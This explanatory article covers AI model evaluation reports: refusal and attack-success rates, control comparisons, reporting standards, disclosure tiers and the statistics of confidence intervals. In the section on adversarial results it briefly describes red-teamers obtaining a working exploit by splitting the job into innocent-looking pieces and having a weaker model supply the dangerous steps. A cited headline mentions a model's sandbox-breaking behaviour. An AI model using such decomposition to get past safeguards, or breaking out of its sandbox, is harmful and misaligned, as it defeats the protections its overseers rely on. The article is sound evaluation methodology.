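# Model evaluation reports: combining capability scores, control comparisons, refusal rates and adversarial results

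## What a model evaluation report contains

A model evaluation report, or model report, gives the results of tests on one AI model and the conclusions the writers draw from them. Most readers know these reports as "system cards" or "model cards", which developers publish alongside a new model. The model is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer by itself.

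Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fairly typical example. It reports tests in seven areas: the catastrophic risks listed in Anthropic's own safety policy (help with biological weapons, for instance), cyber attacks, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent with tools, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and general capabilities. Much of this material has little to do with whether the model is safe to release. The case for or against release depends mostly on four kinds of result: capability scores, control comparisons, refusal rates and adversarial test results.

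### From two pages to two hundred

Model reports started with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which was presented at a conference in January 2019 and proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Companies were then selling face recognition and similar systems whose errors came to light only in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such errors disproportionately affected darker-skinned women. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply to show how a part performs under different test conditions.

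The proposed card had nine sections. They covered basic facts about the model, its intended uses, the conditions that might change its performance, the performance measures, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. The numerical results were the core of the card and broke performance down by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

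Each of those programs does one job, so its developer can name the intended use and count the errors. A general-purpose language model has too many uses to list, so developers added tests for what a malicious user might do with the model, and later for what the model might do on its own, which made the reports longer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gave the length of Anthropic's June 2026 card as 319 pages. The table of contents of the September card runs to page 210. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, as thezvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as linked web pages, with separate pages on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities and on safeguards.

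The reports also change after publication. Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after releasing it. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the scores on a set of health questions on September 22, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Anyone who quotes a number from a report would do well to note the version's date.

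Longer reports have not always made results easier to understand. In Google's 217-page report, thezvi often found scores with no way to tell what they meant. His complaint is more about reporting standards than about the tests.

### Who writes reports, who reads them, and what they are for

Developers write most model evaluation reports and run most of the tests. Anthropic ran most of its September evaluations in-house. Government institutes also test models, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. So do independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. All three kinds of tester can contribute to one release. The institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before it came out, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos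 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers often publish outside findings in their own reports, though the institute has also published results under its own name.

A developer has an interest in its own product doing well. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives independence, including independence in choosing which risks to examine, as a main reason for having outside evaluators. For example, thezvi accused Google of comparing Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. But outside evaluators have limits too, chiefly time. The institute's lightest round of tests takes a few days and its most thorough takes several weeks, which may be longer than the launch schedule allows.

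Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers choosing a model, rival developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and people who suffer from a model's errors and want a remedy. The last group probably gets little from them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs, and a 200-page card is unlikely to have helped those people.

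The most important readers of the results work for the developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before internal use and again before public release, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model OpenAI held back. Developers often have options between releasing a model and withholding it. Anthropic, for example, released one underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is for everyone and has extra blocks on biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users and has fewer blocks. Test results inform such choices through thresholds, which are result levels that trigger a conclusion or a safety measure. Regulators also have a stake in the results. Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, and it engages outside testers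 under that framework.

### Four kinds of result

A capability score is the share of test tasks that a model completes, or some other measure of how well it does them. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Human experts average 0.221. A score like this shows what the model can do, but not whether it helps people do more than they could with a textbook and a search engine.

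To find that out, an evaluator needs a control comparison, which is the difference between a result with the thing under test and the same measurement without it. "Control" always has this experimental sense here, though in AI safety it also refers to ways of restraining a model. For example, evaluators could ask novices to work through a simulated part of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this design. A model's uplift is the difference between people's results with the model and their results with the tools they would otherwise have.

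Such trials are slow and costly, so developers often compare the new model with a reference model instead, an earlier or rival model given the same tests. Anthropic had Mythos 5.2 look for 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled. This difference of 8.3 percentage points does not show how much either model helps a person.

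Some figures that look like control comparisons are expert estimates. In a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, as thezvi quotes the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The exercise had no control group, so these estimates may be accurate but deserve less weight than a measured difference.

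The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that declines 90 of 100 requests for help with a poison has a refusal rate of 90%. This figure has to be read alongside the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. Developers have recently moved to a slightly wider measure. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm, so a safe redirection counts as well as a refusal. Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% and an over-refusal rate of 0%, both measured without the instructions that Anthropic's consumer product adds. OpenAI's "safe completion rate" is similar. Neither is quite a refusal rate, and it would be a mistake to compare the measures as if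 they were the same quantity.

All of these rates come from more or less plain requests, but determined people ask in less direct ways. In an adversarial test, people or programs actively try to make the safeguards fail. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, or of targets on which an attack succeeds. The testing firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 200 queries, half of them harmful and half dual-use (open to good and bad purposes). The attacker got useful information on two, a success rate of 1%.

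It is not always clear what counts as a success. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits, meaning working attacks on known software flaws. It got none from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, the testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic argues that less capable models would probably have produced comparable pieces. That may well be right, but settling it would take a control comparison in which testers try the same attack without Fable 5.1.

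The importance of each result depends on the others. Refusing virology questions hardly affects biological risk if the model has no knowledge of virology. If the model has extensive knowledge, the risk depends almost entirely on how well its safeguards withstand attack.

### What lies behind a number

Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use: refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Any result for a model comes from testing it with some of these on and others off. Anthropic measured the 94.67% without the filters it runs in production and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the user's words. With the system prompt from its consumer product, the figure was 99.53%. OpenAI likewise tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training) without its production safeguards, so those results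 describe only one layer of the protection that users meet.

To measure capability, evaluators often test a version of the model with refusals and filters removed or reduced. Otherwise, a model that declines a virology question gets the same score as one that cannot answer it. Anthropic calls this version "helpful-only". It used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, and even that snapshot occasionally refused.

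Elicitation is the prompting, tools and amount of computing power that evaluators use to get a model's best performance on a test. The AI Security Institute rewrites prompts, adjusts settings, gives the model extra training or software tools, and sometimes breaks the safeguards, but it does not claim to get as much out of the model as a motivated attacker could. Changes in a test's set-up can raise or lower scores. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful, so a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models on this test is not meaningful either.

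A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each response counts as a success, a failure or a refusal. At the AI Security Institute, language models grade answers against expert-written rubrics, and staff calibrate them against scores from human experts. The grader's rules can affect a score as much as the model's behaviour does. Fable 5.1's 94.67% was lower than Claude Opus 5's 96.34%, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the responses it marked down actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient grader would have reported a smaller gap between the two models.

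Chance also affects the rate, since a test uses a limited number of prompts and a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's rate as 94.67% plus or minus 0.73 percentage points, or 93.94% to 95.40%. If this is a 95% interval, the usual convention, about 95 in 100 ranges computed the same way from fresh runs of the test would contain the true rate. Opus 5's interval starts at 96.18%, above the top of that range, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The grader is still a good explanation, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance. It would be just as narrow if the grading rules were odd or the prompts were unlike real requests.

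### Model M

Model M is an invented model used as a worked example. Its developer has finished training it and must decide whether to release it, and with which safeguards. The developer is concerned about whether Model M would help a person with some basic scientific training obtain or make a pathogen capable of mass harm. Before any testing, the developer's summary has a row for each kind of result but no numbers.

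| Kind of result | What it shows | Result for Model M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | What the model can do on biology tasks | | |
| Control comparison | How much better people do with the model than without it | | |
| Refusal rate | How often the model declines harmful biology requests | | |
| Adversarial result | How often the safeguards fail when someone tries to break them | | |

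## The information each result needs, and how often reports give it

Readers will need more than the numbers and confidence intervals that the developer of Model M puts in the four rows. To interpret the capability score, for instance, they need to know what the questions were like, who marked the answers, whether the safeguards were on, and how well people do on the same questions. In clinical medicine, the CONSORT guidelines list the details that reports of trials should include. The closest equivalent for model reports is STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

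STREAM covers benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test tasks, on chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The misuse scenario the test bears on, the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
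| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompting, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the evaluator obtained them, or a reason for their absence and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

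Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a set of further details. A report gets 1 point if it meets the minimum and gives all or most of the further details, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. For uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Only information in the report itself counts, so details that appear only in the paper that introduced the test earn no points. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones, so fewer than 28 criteria apply to most tests.

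STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A developer could run a weak test on a dangerous model, describe the test completely, and get full marks, but readers would then have enough detail to see that the test was weak. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

### What one score loses

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in 2026. Without more information, a reader might conclude that models had learned no virology in between.

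The missing detail is the answer format. o3 had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test, recommends a much harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and Anthropic used that format for at least one earlier model. The format also matters for comparisons within OpenAI's own report, where o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. When SecureBio ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so OpenAI is hardly to blame. But if the report had left out the format, readers would have had no reason to doubt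 that the two models were equally good at virology.

The human baseline also depends on the format. The experts averaged 22.1% on the harder version, so their score can be compared with o3's 44%, which is about twice as high, but not with o3's 59%.

When a report omits confidence intervals, readers can't tell whether a gap between two scores is real or due to chance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better.

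Without the elicitation details, a reader can't tell how much more the model could do. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra software support, higher computing limits and the best of five answers. Another of their examples treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. If a developer applied that threshold to the first example, the 47.3% score would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, but the 63.7% score would not.

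Readers also need to know which safeguards were on, because a version without them doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that makes a model "helpful-only" can make it worse at the task. They would therefore like developers to test both versions.

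### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently checked the report against every criterion that applied and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The three analysts settled their disagreements in meetings, occasionally by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the grades. All three analysts had also helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

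None of the reports scored high. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, and another test in the same report met 8 of 22. The best-documented test met 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The results are better if each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the three reports. By that measure, the companies met 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, including eight fully. (The total is 23 rather than 28, probably because of the alternatives.) Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results but not the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included, and those two gave no confidence intervals.

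Google's results were hard to interpret because its report omitted human expert scores. The report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat outperformed earlier Gemini models, which is little evidence of how dangerous it is. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. At least one of these comparisons favours the model, since the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did. Even so, the human scores are more informative than a comparison with earlier Gemini models.

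None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these omissions:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and a reader could not tell whether they called for recalling facts or for planning. Developers may fear giving away dangerous details or having the question end up in training data. Reed and colleagues think that a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out would carry little risk.
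- **Full elicitation details.** The reports gave some basic information, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a more determined effort would have raised the scores. Some of these details might help attackers or competitors.
- **Conditions that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain what combination of results would have led to a higher risk level. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" that it used internally.

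The last of these is probably the most serious. If a developer never says what would have counted against its conclusion, readers can't tell whether any test result could have changed it. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which a hypothetical developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include an uplift for novices of at least 30 percentage points and a success rate of at least 40% for testers trying to get past the safeguards. The developer might have chosen bad thresholds, but it could not change them unnoticed after seeing the results.

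These grades are now old, and the sample was unrepresentative. Reed and colleagues chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. But all three reports came out before STREAM existed, and the analysts' impression was that reporting was getting more detailed over time. Nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for any 2026 report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies across six domains, but it is not a substitute for STREAM grades. OpenAI leads the risk assessment domain partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations, and the breadth of a company's testing doesn't show whether a reader could interpret any particular result.

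### Evaluation Cards

Grading reports by hand takes analysts a lot of work. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, automated part of the job. Their system merges public descriptions of benchmarks, records of evaluation runs and basic facts about models into one machine-readable record. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results from 30 organisations (the body of the paper gives 101,955 results).

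Each record ties a score to exactly what the evaluator measured. For example, the system records the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, as accuracy on the advanced questions of a version called MATH-500, as presented by the model-comparison site Artificial Analysis. Two scores labelled "MATH" that come from different questions then no longer look like the same measurement. The system also flags whether someone else could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether several reports of it are comparable, but unlike STREAM, it gives no grades.

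Ghosh and colleagues found large gaps:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on the length of the model's output was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, for 93.9%.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the system looks for.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
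- In 181 cases, the system could compare results from several organisations on the same metric. The scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of them.

For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

The data come from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions, so a developer may have stated a temperature somewhere that the system missed. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which may explain some of the 94 disagreements. Still, most scores are reported by only one party, and the disagreements show why relying on such scores is risky.

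Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) make a similarly named but much simpler proposal in *EvalCards*. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary sheet for one model's results. When they tried to fill it in for three models, they often could not. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found only an average safety score over six datasets, so they could not separate its performance on toxicity from its performance on hallucination. In its announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0, Google mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings.

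### Official advice and legal duties

Government bodies have begun to give similar advice, though it covers some kinds of result much better than others. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST invited comments until March 31, and the guide still seems to be a draft. It is voluntary and applies only to automated benchmarks, with sections on choosing the benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

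An international network of government AI institutes has also worked on this subject and reached what NIST (2026) calls a "preliminary consensus" at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) followed in July. It omits adversarial testing and even automated tests of refusals. It also omits the interpretation of results, to which STREAM devotes five criteria.

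The Canadian guidance, one of a series of posts by members of the network, is less technical and applies to evaluations of every kind. Under this guidance, evaluators should state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. The general duty to disclose conflicts is a useful addition because STREAM covers only particular relationships, such as the affiliations of the people who wrote or graded a test.

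For Model M, the developer would have plenty of guidance on reporting the capability score but much less for the other three rows. STREAM gives some preliminary advice on uplift studies, mainly that reports should explain how the evaluators chose and designed the task, and it points to the standards for clinical trials. For refusal rates and adversarial results there are only general principles, even though decisions about release often depend on them.

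The law also sets some minimum contents for reports. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which requires them to send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must describe the model, the risk assessment, the evaluations and the safeguards, and include random samples of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. It must also justify the decision to go ahead and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These requirements nearly cover two of the things that Reed and colleagues could not find in public reports. However, the public gets at most a summary of the report.

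Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The act does not mention answer formats, confidence intervals or elicitation, so a developer could comply and still score badly on STREAM. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, broadly follows California's approach.

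### What the public does not see

Developers have some good reasons to keep details back. Test questions about making weapons can teach people something about how to make them, and a full account of a successful jailbreak shows readers how to repeat it. Even drawing attention to a danger may lead someone to consider causing it. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score higher on the test without being more capable. The Canadian guidance therefore recommends holding back part of each dataset, probably a large part, so that an independent body can compare a model's score on the secret questions with its score on the public ones. Some details, such as elicitation methods, may also be commercially valuable.

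The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of biological evaluations into three tiers:

| Tier | Who gets the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, models tested, example tasks, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation techniques |
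| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The three reports that contained no example question came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all members of the Forum. The Forum's brief recommends publishing an example with the hazardous parts removed, so safety is a weak reason for omitting one. It is less clear how much reports should disclose about elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want a detailed public account, while the Forum puts it in the second tier because its experts could not agree on full disclosure.

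The tier can also depend on the result. Some of the experts the Forum consulted argue that a developer who claims a model lacks a dangerous capability should disclose more, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to keep secret. A developer whose model has crossed a threshold may keep most of the details private. This seems reasonable, but public reports are then likely to become less informative as models become more dangerous.

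Third-party attestation is meant to cover details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the public report. STREAM then treats the details as if the developer had published them. For elicitation, Reed and colleagues suggest that the outside body check whether the developer followed best practice and say so publicly.

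The value of an attestation depends on what the outside body saw and what it vouches for. "We received the elicitation protocol" is a much weaker statement than "we read the protocol and a sample of transcripts, and we think the developer made a serious effort". Either way, readers must trust the outside body's judgement, since they can't examine the evidence themselves.

An outside evaluator can also publish its own results. SecureBio reports that it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filters switched off. The model exceeded all the expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, while its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio follows a standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, and plans to keep publishing such reports independently of developers when it thinks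 transparency calls for it. These results are useful evidence about GPT-5.5, but unlike an attestation, they don't show whether the tests OpenAI ran in private were any good.

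## Capability scores and their uncertainty

To fill in the first row of its summary, the developer of Model M gives the model 200 questions about practical laboratory biology, with safeguards off so that refusals aren't counted as wrong answers. A grader marks each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the capability score is the average mark. Model M gets 124 questions right, or 62%. Human experts average 55% on the same questions.

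Model M's score depends partly on luck, so the developer has to work out how much difference luck could make before concluding that Model M is better at this than the experts.

### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a very large pool of similar questions. The model has some true average over the whole pool, and its score on the test is an estimate of that average. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. When every mark is 0 or 1, the formula is

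standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For Model M this is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points.

The central limit theorem implies that averages over many independent questions roughly follow a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the 95% confidence interval is 62% plus or minus 6.7 points, or 55.3% to 68.7%. The experts' 55% is just below this interval, so on this calculation Model M beats the experts.

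Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root. The formula also needs changing when a grader gives partial credit, since the marks then vary less than 0s and 1s with the same average. Meta used the simple formula throughout its report on Llama 3, and Miller points out that this probably made some of its intervals too wide.

Standard errors can also show whether two organisations' results for the same model conflict. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the benchmark itself and got 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. The gap is smaller than one standard error, so it gives no reason to suspect Google of inflating its score.

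### Questions that come in groups

The calculation for Model M is flawed because the formula requires independent questions. These questions come in 50 groups of four, and the answers in each group tend to be all right or all wrong because they depend on knowledge of the same laboratory procedure. The correlation within groups is 0.4. The simple formula would be fine if the correlation were 0, but if it were 1, the four answers would always match and the test would in effect have 50 questions.

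For groups of equal size, the correction multiplies the square of the standard error by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation. With m = 4 and r = 0.4, this factor is 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, so the 200 questions give only about as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.1 points, and the interval widens to 52.0% to 72.0%.

| Calculation for Model M | Score | 95% confidence interval | Excludes the experts' 55%? |
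|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the questions as independent | 62% | 55.3% to 68.7% | Yes |
| Allowing for the groups of four | 62% | 52.0% to 72.0% | No |

The developer should put the wider interval in its summary, and it can no longer claim that Model M outperforms experts on this kind of question. It can't claim the opposite either, since the model's true average could easily be 65% or 70%. The gap is even less certain than this comparison suggests, because the comparison treats the experts' 55% average as exact when it also has a margin of error.

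Miller recommends a more general version of the correction, the clustered standard error, which also works for groups of different sizes:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + S / n² )

SE is the ordinary standard error. For each pair of questions from the same group, the evaluator subtracts the overall average mark from each question's mark and multiplies the two differences. S is the sum of these products, counting each pair in both orders. A product is positive and widens the interval if the model gets both questions right or both wrong, but is negative and narrows it if the model gets only one right.

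Miller compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic's models. The difference was largest on DROP, a reading test that has several questions about each passage. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points and the clustered one gave 1.34, about three times as much. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed (0.46 to 0.51).

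The correction for clustering can be huge or negligible, and readers can't reliably guess which from the number of questions. They need the clustered standard error itself or the results for individual questions.

### Running the same question again

The developer might hope to narrow the interval by running all 200 questions ten times. If Model M still got 62% of the 2,000 answers right, the simple formula with n = 2,000 would give an interval of 59.9% to 64.1%, which would appear to settle the comparison with the experts.

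But ten answers to one question usually provide less information about a model's overall ability than one answer to each of ten questions. If Model M can't identify why a certain procedure fails, it will probably get that question wrong nearly every time, and the extra failures reveal very little about how it would do on other procedures. Repeated answers to a question are another kind of group, and they are often very highly correlated.

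Miller makes this precise by splitting the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance of the score = ( variance between questions + variance within questions / K ) / n

Scores vary between questions because some are harder than others, and within questions because the model can answer the same one differently on different runs. Running each question K times instead of once shrinks only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the variance 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Running each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The correct method is to average the runs for each question, then calculate the standard error from those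 averages, still with n = 200.

Some evaluators set the temperature to zero instead, so that the model gives much the same answer every time. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn variance within questions into variance between them, which extra runs can't reduce.

Repeated runs are still valuable because they measure consistency. A model that scores 70% may always fail the same 30% of tasks, or it may fail different ones each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that reports should distinguish these cases, since a user can plan around fixed weaknesses but not unpredictable ones. A study of 14 models by the same researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

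Consistency also affects what a score means for misuse. Some reports use "pass@k", the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in k attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. The 97% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily tell which attempt worked, but if checking each answer would take weeks in a laboratory, the relevant figure is probably closer to 30%.

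### The difference between two models

When two models take the same test, evaluators can compare them more precisely, without adding questions, by comparing their results question by question. Suppose one model scores 68% and another 60% on the same 200 independent questions. If the evaluator instead calculates a standard error for each score and combines them, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from −1.4 to 17.4 points, so the models might be equally good.

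That calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same questions. If the test happens to contain a lot of hard ones, both scores drop, and the difference between them may hardly change. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. An evaluator who has the correlation between the two models' marks can get the same result from

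paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

With a correlation of 0.5, the interval in the example narrows to between 1.4 and 14.6 points and no longer includes zero, even though the evaluator has asked no extra questions. Anyone who has only the two published scores has to use the wider interval, so Miller would like reports to include the paired difference and the correlation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes the same view and introduces evalstats, a software package built around intervals for paired differences.

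Even with pairing, detecting small differences requires a large test. Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 969 independent questions under fairly typical assumptions. In another of his examples, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect only gaps of at least 13.2 points when each model answers each question once. Ten answers per question reduce this minimum to 7.5 points. Many published comparisons between models involve gaps smaller than that, and some large gaps will also arise by chance in a report with dozens of comparisons.

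### These questions, or questions like these

Miller assumes a large pool of similar questions, and evaluators often make the same assumption without saying so. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that people tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

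If Model M gave the same answers on every run, its benchmark accuracy would be 62% with no uncertainty, and it would beat the 55% baseline on this test. The interval of 52.0% to 72.0% is for its generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the relevant measure here because the developer is worried about someone making a pathogen, and that person will not face these 200 questions. Benchmark accuracy is more useful for narrow purposes, such as checking whether a software update has changed a model's answers.

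Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different calculations. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, the simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy when the questions are independent, but the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. As a result, two models can differ clearly on a benchmark while it remains uncertain which would do better on similar questions.

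Keller and colleagues also recommend a method called the generalized linear mixed model, which other fields have used for a long time. The simplest version assumes that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on its ability and the question's difficulty:

log( chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer ) = ability − difficulty

The evaluator fits this equation to the results of many models on many questions to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The evaluator also assumes that the difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and can then estimate how a model would do on questions outside the test.

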